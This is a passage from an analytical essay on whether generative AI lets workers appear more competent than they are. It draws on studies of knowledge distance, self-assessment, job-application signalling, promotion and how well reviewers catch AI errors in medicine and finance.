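| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | About 3.4 |

With AI, the technologists outlined articles about as well as the people whose job it was, and better than those people did without AI. When they wrote the articles, AI did not improve their grades, which averaged about 3.4 with or without it. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports that AI cut participants' average writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

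The researchers explain the pattern by *knowledge distance*, or how far a person's existing knowledge is from what the task requires. Rand compares it to a musician changing instruments. A clarinettist can pick up another woodwind fairly easily but would struggle with a violin. Marketing specialists and web analysts both think about how to draw readers in and persuade them to act, whereas a developer's writing experience is mostly in technical documents, where shorter and plainer is better. AI helps people across a short distance, but beyond a point the researchers call the GenAI wall, it no longer narrows the gap much.

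Interviews after the experiment showed what went wrong for the technologists. Many simply pasted the model's text into their articles, and others made it worse by editing it. According to *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), those who edited cut phrases they saw as marketing spin, shortened articles below the length search engines favour, and removed the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist, who had never written such an article, said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'". If these edits did as much damage as the interviews suggest, some technologists would have earned a higher grade by leaving the draft alone.

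A worker's distance from the field matters less for an outline than for an article. An outline follows a template, and even a newcomer can tell whether the suggested headings make sense. Writing an article takes hundreds of small decisions about tone and emphasis, and each requires some idea of what a good article looks like.

The IG results support the first premise less than they seem to. The marketing specialists matched the experts at writing, but a former IG executive who oversaw the company's AI work told Harvard Business Review that they already "knew what good content looked like". They could judge the draft, so they were not claiming a skill they lacked when they handed it in. The technologists could not judge it, and their articles were visibly weaker. Using AI as cover requires people to produce good work they cannot judge, but in this experiment the people who could not judge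 the work mostly could not produce it either. The outlines may be an exception, although the researchers think the technologists could judge those too.

The groups were also small. If half of the 12 web analysts used AI, the expert standard is based on about six people. An average of 3.4 is also not disastrous. An editor comparing the articles would probably have preferred the specialists', but an editor who received only a technologist's article might well have published it.

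### Where AI makes skilled people worse

In an earlier BCG experiment, AI misled consultants who, unlike the technologists and novice coders, were working within their own field. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), published in *Organization Science*, gives the final results of the experiment, which was run in 2023 with 758 of the firm's consultants. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and others used GPT-4 after a short course on how to instruct it.

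About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps from first ideas to a press release. Those who used GPT-4 completed 12 percent more of the steps and worked about 25 percent faster. Graders gave their answers 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10 on average, against 4.4 for consultants without AI. The GPT-4 users who had done worse on a test beforehand gained the most.

The other participants advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of figures and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how a careful reader would interpret it. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4, given all the material, would recommend the wrong brand.

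Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent of those using GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who used GPT-4 and took a course. The course may have reduced accuracy by making consultants more willing to trust the tool, since those who took it finished fastest, in about 26 minutes compared with 38 for those without AI. But the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

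The term *jagged frontier* refers to the uneven boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does harm. This boundary doesn't track how hard tasks are for people. Two tasks that seem equally hard to a consultant can fall on opposite sides, even within a single project, so success with one is poor evidence about the next. A consultant would soon learn where the boundary lay if AI could do every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it.

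The brand case shows that AI's mistakes can be hard for others to see. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness. They gave higher marks to consultants who had used GPT-4, whether their answers were right or wrong. The researchers chose the case because GPT-4 would fail it, so it doesn't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary work.

It also complicates the first premise. Most of the consultants who went wrong with AI could presumably have solved the case without it, since more than four in five of the comparison group did. They had the competence to check the recommendation but did not use it, even though the firm had tied part of their bonus to their performance. A manager who sees an analyst miss an error in a model's forecast therefore cannot conclude that the analyst knows nothing about pumps. More training would help an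 analyst who does not understand the forecast, but it might not help one who understands it and did not check it.

### Whether workers know where their competence ends

A worker who knew exactly which parts of a draft they could not judge could tell its readers, but a novice who sincerely believes they understand the model's forecast would not know to warn anyone. The number of such novices depends on how well people can assess work they have done with AI.

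In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every problem before answering. On average, they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. A large sample who had earlier taken the same test without help averaged 9.5.

Their confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to whether those answers were right. On a scale of 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. For 36 of the 246, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Someone who rechecked only the answers they felt unsure of would have missed most of their mistakes.

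Psychologists often find that the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. In the study's statistical model, this pattern disappeared when people used AI, although the lowest scorers' guesses about their own scores were still the furthest off. People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, though the association was weak. The main results held in a second experiment, which paid its 452 participants for judging their performance accurately and included a group working without AI.

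Participants may have overestimated their joint score largely because they overestimated the model. They thought that the model working alone would have got 17.7 problems right, but it averaged 13.7. This error was about as large as the error in their estimates of the joint score. They do not seem to have mistaken the model's ability for their own, because they thought they would have got 11.6 right without AI and so knew that it had helped them.

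BCG's novice data scientists made a similar mistake. Wiles and colleagues asked them before and after the tasks how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. GPT-4 could not solve four of the later problems, including choosing the best next move in noughts and crosses and splitting a restaurant bill. Consultants who had just used ChatGPT rated its chances on these four 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did. Working with the model for several hours, on tasks it could not do alone, had made them worse at judging its limits.

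But AI does not distort every kind of self-assessment. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. One group had no AI. All five groups slightly underestimated themselves, by 0.9 of a question without AI and 0.5 with ordinary AI access, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Fernandes and colleagues had asked people to judge a score they had earned with a model, which may be harder because it requires knowing how often the model was right.

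If so, the novice with the pump forecast may have a fairly accurate idea of how little they know about pumps. Their mistake would be to think this hardly matters because the model can supply the knowledge they lack. If a manager asked, the analyst might admit to not understanding pump wear but still say the forecast is right.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People working without AI can tell when they reach the limit of their knowledge because the work becomes difficult. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent AI answers weaken the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check themselves, especially novices. An analyst looking for the failure rate of old pumps without AI might search for an hour, find nothing and tell the manager so. With a model, the analyst gets a figure in seconds and never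 gets stuck.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people admit that they do not know something when they have AI advice. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), a working paper on how firms using AI will form their future experts, relies on these experiments to explain why assisted work may fail to build expertise.

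In the last of the five experiments, some participants automatically saw the model's answer beside each question. They declined to answer 1 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent without AI. The results were much the same in the earlier experiments, where people had to ask for the advice.

Across the experiments with no money at stake, people with AI got 9.2 percent of the questions right, compared with 27.5 percent for people without it. Some people with AI must have replaced their own correct answer with the model's wrong one. They were also more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 for people without AI in the one experiment that measured confidence.

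Financial incentives helped a little. Participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to make money by answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Under these rules, people who saw the advice automatically declined 7 percent of the time, up from 1 percent, and their share of right answers doubled from 7 to 14 percent. They still declined far less often than people without AI, who did so 39 percent of the time under the same rules. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI reduces people's willingness to suspend judgment but not their ability to do so. Ten cents is a small stake, and they did not test whether a risk to someone's job or reputation would have a larger effect.

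The paper argues that because the advice was almost always wrong, following it cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants did not know that the researchers had rigged the questions. Anyone who had found chatbots usually right about facts had a decent reason to expect the same here. The fall from 35 percent to 1 percent may therefore reflect ordinary trust, applied where it was not warranted. The paper suggests another explanation, that seeing a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough. The experiments cannot separate the two.

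Either explanation is bad news for the manager of the pump report. The analyst would help most by writing that they do not know how often old pumps fail, but the experiments suggest that few people will admit this once a model has supplied a figure. The experiments used film trivia, though, which is very different from engineering, and an analyst who has to defend the report to a client has more reason for caution than someone answering a quiz for a small payment.

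### What stronger models change

Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that any given task may fall inside the frontier when the next model comes out, and Candelon and Bojinov write that the wall will shift as AI improves. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question, about a vehicle in a little-known film, but often answered the others correctly.

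At IG, a better model would mainly have helped the technologists. If its first draft had already suited the website, they would only have had to leave it unchanged for their articles to be as good as the marketing specialists'. The grades would then no longer have shown which group understood marketing, though the technologists would have understood it no better than before. Stronger models make the first premise true of more tasks, including tasks further from what the worker knows.

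More accurate models also make it more reasonable not to check. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is usually correct, which Catrinescu argues is the case that matters most in a career. Suppose a model's forecasts are right 98 times in 100 and the analyst's own are right 70 times. Following the model is the better bet on every forecast, but an analyst who always follows it never gets the practice that would have taught them to recognise the two it gets wrong.

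Errors are also one of the main ways cover fails, so fewer errors should make it last longer. Suppose that a model puts an error in a fraction *p* of an analyst's reports, that someone catches each error with probability *q*, and that the first one caught reveals that the analyst cannot judge the work. The analyst then lasts an average of 1/(*pq*) reports. If one report in ten contains an error and reviewers catch half of the errors, the average is 20 reports, or ten months at two reports a month. If the model errs in only one report in a hundred, the average rises to 200 reports, or more than eight years.

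This alone does not mean that more errors get through before reviewers catch the first one. The average number missed by then is (1 − *q*)/*q*, where *q* is the share of errors reviewers catch, and it does not depend on how often the model errs. If reviewers catch half, they miss one error on average before the first catch, over ten months with the weaker model and over eight years with the stronger, which is an improvement.

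The result changes if the remaining errors are harder to catch, which seems likely because better models should first stop making the blunders anyone would notice. If reviewers catch only one in ten of the stronger model's errors, nine get through on average before the first is caught, and the analyst lasts 1,000 reports, which at two a month is longer than a working life. Clients still receive fewer bad reports than with the weaker model, since undetected errors fall from one report in twenty to fewer than one in a hundred. But the weaker model's errors would probably have exposed the analyst within the first year, while the firm was still checking a newcomer's work closely and had not yet given them a client with unusual pumps.

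## Finished work as evidence of competence

As long as nobody catches the errors in an analyst's reports, each polished report strengthens the firm's belief that the analyst understands pumps. The argument's second premise is that finished work no longer justifies such beliefs. Economists have long had a model of when work reveals ability. Data from an online freelance market show what happened to one kind of work, the written job application, once AI could produce it.

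### How a signal separates people

Employers can't observe competence directly, so they rely on signals. A signal is something observable that indicates a hidden quality because it is harder to produce without that quality. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, with education as the main example. In his model, a degree can show employers who is able even if the courses teach nothing useful, as long as less able people would need so much more effort to earn one that they decide not to.

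Suppose an analyst would spend up to five days' effort to gain a reputation for competence. Without AI, a good pump report takes a competent analyst two days and a novice ten. Only the competent analyst writes it, so the firm can rightly treat the report as evidence of competence. With AI, the same report takes the competent analyst one day and the novice a day and a half. Both now hand it in, so the firm can no longer use the report to tell which of them is competent.

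The firm could respond by asking for more reports. Four would take the competent analyst four days and the novice six, so the novice would give up and the firm could tell them apart again. But the competent analyst would then spend four days proving their competence, instead of the two it used to take. If a model can write the report in minutes for either of them, no realistic number of reports will tell them apart.

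Vaccari (2026) models AI-assisted work in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* and finds that able people may have to produce so much more to stand out that the extra work outweighs the effort AI saves them. When standing out takes more effort than the recognition is worth, able and less able people can end up handing in the same work. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) reach similar results in *AI and the Market for Signals*, which models early-career work that builds skill as well as showing it. In their model, weaker workers submit AI output as their own, while the strongest use none and may work harder than before to stay ahead. Once AI output costs almost nothing, effort collapses and standing out leaves nobody better off.

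### What a polished report is worth as evidence

Real signals are less clear-cut than in Spence's model, because some competent people write poor reports and some less competent people write good ones by luck. Suppose a firm has 200 analysts, half of them competent, and each writes one report. If competent analysts produce a polished report 90 percent of the time and the others 20 percent, 90 of the 110 polished reports come from competent analysts. A manager who reads a polished report can therefore be 82 percent sure that its author is competent, up from 50 percent before seeing it.

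Suppose a manager oversees 100 competent analysts and 100 who are not. If AI enables 95 percent of the first group and 85 percent of the second to produce a polished report, a polished report raises the manager's confidence that its author is competent from 50 percent to only 53 percent (95 out of 180).

A poor report is still evidence that its writer lacks competence, since only a quarter of the analysts who write one are competent. But just 20 of the 200 analysts now write one, down from 90.

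The harm depends on whether the manager knows that the rates have changed. If so, the manager will see that the report is weak evidence and can look for something better. A manager who still uses the old rates will expect about 33 of the 180 polished reports to come from people who are not competent, when the true number is 85.

Seeing more reports may not help the manager much. A polished report used to multiply the odds that its author is competent by 4.5 (90 divided by 20). With AI it multiplies them by only 1.12, so it now takes 14 polished reports in a row to justify the confidence that one used to. That number assumes each report is independent evidence. But a novice who has learned to get one polished report from a model will probably get the next thirteen the same way, so all 14 may be little better as evidence than the first alone.

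### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where clients post tasks and freelancers bid for them. Between January 2021 and July 2024, these jobs attracted 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short written proposal. The researchers had a language model grade more than 1.6 million of the proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had read the job description and understood the task. They gave the most weight to how well the writer had tailored the proposal to the job.

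Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, tailoring a proposal better by one standard deviation (a typical difference between proposals) raised a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Clients had good reason to care about tailoring, because freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth a price cut of $14.85. Tailoring also no longer predicted how well the job went, although this finding comes from only 1,659 hires.

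The proposals' scores varied more in 2024 than before ChatGPT, so clients could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference revealed less about the person who submitted it. Similarly, a manager might still see that some reports are better than others after quality has stopped reflecting the writer's competence.

To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert built a statistical model of the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it without written proposals. Clients in the simulation saw only prices and a few facts such as a freelancer's rating and country. They hired freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often, partly because able freelancers tended to have higher costs and clients could see little besides price. Wages fell by 5 percent, which saved clients about as much as they lost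 from weaker hires.

The simulation removes all the information in proposals, but the real market had lost only part of it by 2024. The 19 percent figure therefore shows what could happen if writing became worthless as evidence. AI's actual effect so far is probably smaller.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the same website's launch of an AI tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare people with and without access. Their data cover eight months and 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job description.

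Using the AI writing tool raised the tailoring of freelancers' letters by 1.31 standard deviations on average, and access to it helped the weakest writers most. Freelancers sent more than three quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from clients to promising applicants) weakened by 52 percent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Clients could not see who had used the tool, and the link with callbacks also weakened by 36 percent among letters written without it. Some of those writers may have used ChatGPT instead, but any who wrote their own letters lost some of the credit for doing so.

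Experience seems to have helped clients notice the change. Clients who had recently hired on the site cut the weight they gave to tailoring by 51 percent, compared with 29 percent for other clients. Clients also relied more on evidence that applicants could not produce with AI. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which reflects past work and reviews, grew 22 percent stronger.

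Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that clients filled or that freelancers completed. This is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, since a market can fill the same number of jobs with different people, and a weaker programmer may still finish a $100 task. But it suggests that clients who have other evidence of competence can lose one signal with little visible harm, at least over the five months studied.

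### When AI makes expertise easier to see

AI can make written work less reliable evidence of the writer's expertise. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise, and the researchers checked those judgments against the writers' known experience. When writers could use ChatGPT, evaluators' errors grew by 4 to 9 percent. Evaluators also asked for more of the costlier kinds of evidence, such as background investigations.

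In the researchers' model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, boost from AI and luck. If AI gives everyone the same boost, evaluators can learn as much from the pitches as before. If novices get a bigger boost, the gap between them and the experts narrows and evaluators make more mistakes. If experts get a much bigger boost, the gap widens and they make fewer mistakes.

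Across the whole sample, novices gained slightly more than experts, but the difference could be due to chance. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately when the writers had ChatGPT. Awkward English had probably hidden what some of them knew.

The second premise therefore depends on who benefits most from AI. A model could make an engineer's competence easier to see by turning their rough notes into clear prose, but it hides a novice's lack of competence when it also supplies the content.

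### From hiring to judgements inside a firm

The IG experiment gives some evidence from inside a company. When technologists and web analysts used AI, an editor could hardly have told them apart by their outlines alone, but could still have done so by their finished articles.

Readers who know a subject well can fail to notice that AI did the work. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a field experiment at a British university in which examiners missed 94 percent of the AI-written exam answers and gave them higher marks than real students' answers.

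But managers know much more about their staff than clients on Freelancer.com know about applicants. In Galdin and Silbert's data, more than 99.9 percent of applications came from people who had never worked for that client. The pump analyst's manager hears the analyst answer questions in meetings and sees what happens when a client phones with a problem. An application also had no use except to win the job, and before ChatGPT freelancers spent about a minute and a half on each one. The firm needs the pump report no matter who wrote it, so it can't stop asking for reports just because they have become poor evidence of competence.

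Freelance clients' main alternative, relying on a worker's past ratings, works less well inside a firm. A freelancer's ratings come from customers who have seen whether the program runs, but an analyst's record may consist largely of reports that managers liked. If a model wrote those too, the record is no better evidence of the analyst's competence than the latest report.

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models a professor deciding whether to recommend a research assistant, a judgement much like the manager's. AI can take over routine tasks, such as writing polished code or a literature review, so the quality of that work no longer reflects the assistant's ability. Tasks where AI can only help still show what the assistant can do. A professor who keeps judging assistants by their routine work will give less and less reliable recommendations. The result is theoretical, and the boundary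 between the two kinds of task will move as models improve.

The second premise is too strong if taken literally, because even in the freelance market, tailored writing kept about half of its link with callbacks. The evidence supports the weaker claim that finished work has lost much of its value as evidence of competence where AI can do most of the work and helps weaker workers more. How much this matters to a firm depends on what else its managers see. The most direct test would be to follow employees and check whether ratings of their AI-assisted work still predict what they can do unaided, but none of these studies did this.

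### Who gets promoted

When a firm promotes an analyst it wrongly believes is competent, the mistake also affects everyone whose work that analyst later reviews. Suppose the firm with 200 analysts picks ten managers at random from those who wrote polished reports. At the old rates, about eight of the ten would be competent. At the new rates, about five would be, which is no better than picking at random from the whole staff. If the firm chose its partners in the same way, the chance that a report is reviewed by a manager and a partner who are both incompetent would rise from 3 percent to 22 percent. These rates are invented and real firms consider more than reports, but the effect goes in the same direction wherever polished work counts towards promotion.

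The promoted analyst now approves pump forecasts instead of writing them, and helps choose the next managers. If they cannot judge the substance of a forecast, they have little to go on except polish. They may then rate work more favorably because the person who wrote it has a good reputation, as some of the audit managers did in Tan and Jamal's experiment, and those ratings help preserve the reputation.

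Surveys suggest that AI-assisted work contributes to promotions, but they are weak evidence that it leads to the wrong people being promoted. In September 2026, Use.AI, which sells subscriptions to a bundle of AI models, published a survey of 9,684 workers in Europe and the Americas. Mealha reports in *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* that 52 percent said AI had made them appear more experienced than they were, and 64 percent said they had used it to complete work they could not have done alone. Nineteen percent said AI-assisted work had contributed to a promotion.

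The 19 percent would also include a competent analyst who got promoted after using AI to write twice as many reports. Two other answers are more relevant to missing expertise. Forty-three percent said AI had helped them take on responsibilities they did not yet feel qualified for, and a quarter worried that their employer overestimated their abilities. The survey did not test anyone's competence. Use.AI also has an interest in the main finding, since a product that makes people look more experienced is easy to sell.

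*The AI Workplace Audit* (2026), a survey of 1,000 American workers by Novoresume, which sells résumé help, found that a similar share, one in six, linked a promotion to AI-made work. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed American adults and found that AI rarely performs most or all of a task, so many of Use.AI's 64 percent may have needed AI for only one step or on one occasion. But workers in Epoch AI's survey used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, so AI's contributions often reached the reader much as the model wrote them.

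### Whether the old evidence was worth keeping

One reply is that skill with AI is itself a competence, so a firm that promotes people for AI-assisted work may be promoting the right ones. Employers seem to reward this skill. In a study by Google and the polling company Ipsos, workers who had reorganised much of their work around AI were four times as likely as beginners to say that their AI ability had earned them a promotion (Fortune, 2026). Google sells AI, so it has an interest in this finding, and ambitious people may be more likely both to adopt new tools and to win promotions. Still, the reply is reasonable for jobs that consist of getting good output from a model.

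Finished work is less convincing evidence of competence in jobs that consist of reviewing. Someone can be good at getting a pump forecast from a model but unable to see that the forecast's failure rate is wrong for old pumps. Use.AI's chief executive told Mealha that employers need to know whether a worker can explain the reasoning in an AI-generated answer and find its flaws. A polished report doesn't show whether the worker can do either. Employers don't often check for skill with AI in other ways. In GCheck's *Automation Anxiety Report* (2026), 64 percent of 1,500 American workers said no employer had ever verified their AI skills, though GCheck sells background checks and would benefit if more employers verified these skills.

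Others point out that the old signals were poor and often unfair, and the evidence largely supports them. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the correlation between proposal scores and ability was 0.55 before ChatGPT, so the scores accounted for only about 30 percent of the variation in ability. Cowgill and colleagues' results suggest that experts who were not writing in their first language had come across in pitches as less capable than they were. In a study cited by Vaccari, job seekers who received writing help that did not use generative AI were hired more often, with no sign that employers were less satisfied with them. These job seekers had presumably been losing work because of writing faults that had little to do with the job.

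Still, a poor signal can be better than what replaces it. A freelancer's public record, including past ratings, accounted for only about 3 percent of the differences in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated. Cui and colleagues note that the shift towards work history may also make it harder for newcomers to get started. Inside a firm, managers who stop trusting reports may rely more on personal impressions, which could favour people they already know and like.

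### Interviews, live work and track records

Employers can also look for evidence that AI cannot produce for a candidate, such as a supervised work trial. Vaccari's model includes this kind of evidence and assumes that able people have a bigger advantage there than in written work. In the model, able candidates therefore rely on the trial first and add written work only if the trial is too short to show their ability. The main limit is how much supervised work an employer can watch.

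Some professions are already moving toward assessing people in person. Cetemen and Ozdenoren report that in March 2026 the accountancy body ACCA began moving its exams from candidates' homes to test centres wherever it had places. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) describes a summit of mathematicians that recommended giving less weight to a dissertation's text and more to its in-person defence. A working group in theoretical computer science proposed that hiring committees read at most three works per applicant and ask for a talk at the blackboard.

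In Pal and Park's model, job applicants either study their field deeply or use AI to write many papers without understanding them. Those who understand their field always pass the interview, and it catches a share *t* of the others. If an employer hires only people who pass, deep study raises an applicant's chance of getting the job by *t*, so it is worthwhile only if the extra effort is less than *t* times the value of the job. If the interview catches 60 percent of bluffers and the job is worth ten units of effort, applicants will study deeply only if that takes less than six extra units.

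The interview has no effect if the employer values papers enough to hire on them alone. Every applicant with many papers gets a job however the interview goes, and nobody has a reason to study deeply. Similarly, a tough promotion interview would change little at a consulting firm that promotes whoever turns in the most finished reports.

Interviews can also fail as evidence of competence. In Novoresume's survey, one in seven workers who used AI said they got their current job by having AI feed them answers during a live video interview. An interviewer in the same room is harder to fool, and questions about the candidate's own report might show whether they understand it.

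Track records are better evidence when they show results someone has checked, such as whether a program ran or a forecast came true. But the firm will probably decide on the pump analyst's promotion long before it knows how the forecast turned out.

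## What a reviewer must know to catch an error

An analyst who was promoted for polished reports now has to approve other people's pump forecasts. The argument's third premise is that catching errors in those forecasts takes the same competence as making the forecasts. If any careful reader could catch the errors, it would matter much less that the firm can no longer tell which staff understand pumps.

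### Surface and substantive errors

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) distinguishes surface validation from substantive validation. Surface validation checks plausibility and form, and people can learn it just by working with AI tools. Substantive validation takes knowledge of the field. Without that knowledge, a reviewer can fail to notice that technically correct advice is wrong for the case.

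Suppose a bank uses a model to draft a report on whether to lend to a furniture maker, which would have to repay £1 million a year. The summary gives the company's annual profit as £4.2 million, but the accounts table gives it as £2.4 million. This is a surface error, because a reviewer who knows nothing about lending can see that at least one of the figures must be wrong.

The reviewer finds that the table is right and corrects the summary. The report is now consistent, and the company seems to earn more than twice what it needs to cover the repayments. But £1.5 million of the profit came from selling a warehouse, which the company cannot do again next year. Without the sale it earned £0.9 million, too little to cover the repayments. The table lists the sale and adds it up correctly. An experienced lender would look for one-off income out of habit, but a novice could read the same line without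 realising that it matters.

A reviewer who does not know the subject can miss even a contradiction. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how researchers checked a model's answers about scholarly papers. One noticed that an answer was logically inconsistent because the system had not recognised that two states were mutually exclusive. A reader who did not know this either would have found the answer coherent.

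Lovett argues that people can supervise AI well only if they understand the field independently of it, and calls this dependence the *Validation Tether*. A worker can become very good at instructing models and assembling their output without gaining that understanding. Much of it is tacit, meaning that experts use it but cannot fully put it into words, so a model cannot supply it along with the answer. This claim is theoretical, and Lovett describes the evidence as indirect. The claim is part of a larger argument about how a profession maintains its shared stock of experts.

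The warehouse example also suggests that specialist knowledge matters most for errors that nobody has yet listed. Once a bank has lost money on such a loan, it can add "subtract one-off income" to its checklist, and a novice who follows the list will catch the next case.

### Approval rates

Suppose 1,000 reports come up for review and 100 of them are seriously wrong. An expert catches 80 of the 100 and a novice catches 30. Each also wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 900 good reports.

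| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Good reports approved | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong reports approved | 20 | 70 |
| Approval rate | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Share of approved reports that are wrong | 2.3% | 7.6% |

A report the novice approves is more than three times as likely to be wrong as one the expert approves. Without review, 10 percent of reports would be wrong, so the novice removes only about a quarter of the risk.

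The firm can easily count approvals, but the counts barely distinguish the expert from the novice. Out of 24 reports a year, the expert would approve 21 on average and the novice 22, and luck could easily reverse the order. A manager who noticed the gap might prefer the novice, who sends less work back. The novice could also match the expert's approval rate by rejecting 95 good reports instead of 45, and then 8 percent of the approved reports would be wrong.

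Better models make approval rates even less informative. If only 10 of the 1,000 reports are wrong and both reviewers are as skilled as before, the expert approves 94.3 percent and the novice 94.8 percent. The novice still approves seven wrong reports for every two the expert approves.

The firm has to know which reports were wrong to tell which reviewers can catch errors. Researchers can know this in an experiment because they put the errors in themselves.

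### Novices and experts given wrong advice

In several experiments, people at different stages of medical training received wrong AI advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, had 20 trainee radiologists decide what to do about 15 fictional breast imaging cases. Each case came with a written description of the scan and an AI estimate of cancer risk. Participants saw, at random, either a sound estimate or one that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Half of the trainees were in their first three years, and the others were more advanced and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

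In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 real mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often participants in the two experiments were right.

| Participants | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
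|---|---|---|
| Early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, and their difference in expertise showed only when the suggestions were wrong. If a hospital's tool were usually right, its doctors' overall accuracy would therefore be little help in identifying which of them could catch the tool's mistakes.

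Both experiments support the idea that expertise helps people catch errors, but they differ in how much it helped. The very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms, while the advanced trainees were hardly affected. The trainees may have had an easier job, because the written descriptions already identified the important features of each scan. Unlike the radiologists, they also had not just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

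The trainees' ratings of the AI estimates suggest how expertise helped. On a five-point confidence scale, advanced trainees typically rated the wrong estimates 1. Early-stage trainees typically rated the wrong estimates 3 and the sound ones 4, so they had some doubts but were not sure enough to reject the wrong ones. Each group had only ten people. Every case also came with an estimate, so some of the early-stage trainees' fall in accuracy may reflect the loss of a helpful hint rather than harm from a misleading one.

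Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found an even larger gap among 21 clinicians using software that suggests whether a child has autism. When the software was wrong, the trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two thirds of the time. But only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, far too few to estimate the gap reliably.

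Inexperience can also prevent people from accepting good advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students and the least experienced doctors were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and to keep their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right.

Other research finds that experts sometimes reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites evidence that experienced radiologists are more likely than novices to ignore correct AI suggestions, especially those that contradict their first impression. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials in which doctors using GPT-4 did not reliably do better than GPT-4 alone. Rejecting good advice also creates extra work for colleagues. If the expert in the approval example rejected 15 percent of good reports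 instead of 5 percent, colleagues would have to redo or defend 135 sound reports instead of 45.

All of these studies compared people within medicine. None compared specialists with outsiders who were given checklists and software, which would be the most direct test of the premise.

### Automation bias

The very experienced radiologists presumably knew enough to rate most of the mammograms correctly, since they did so when the suggestions were right. Many of their mistakes look like automation bias, a tendency first described in aviation to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias may know enough to catch an error and still let it through.

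Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers could correct an unfairly harsh grading error. They were significantly less likely to do so when they believed an AI system had made it. Their knowledge of grading cannot explain the difference, because only the supposed source of the error changed.

People can also notice an error and follow the advice anyway. Lovett cites an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which 80.7 percent of participants detected errors in an AI system's recommendations but kept following its wrong advice. Lovett's explanation is that they sensed something was wrong but could not say what. They may instead have known what was wrong but assumed the system was more likely to be right. Knowing more about the field would help in the first case, but in the second a reviewer would need to be more willing to disagree.

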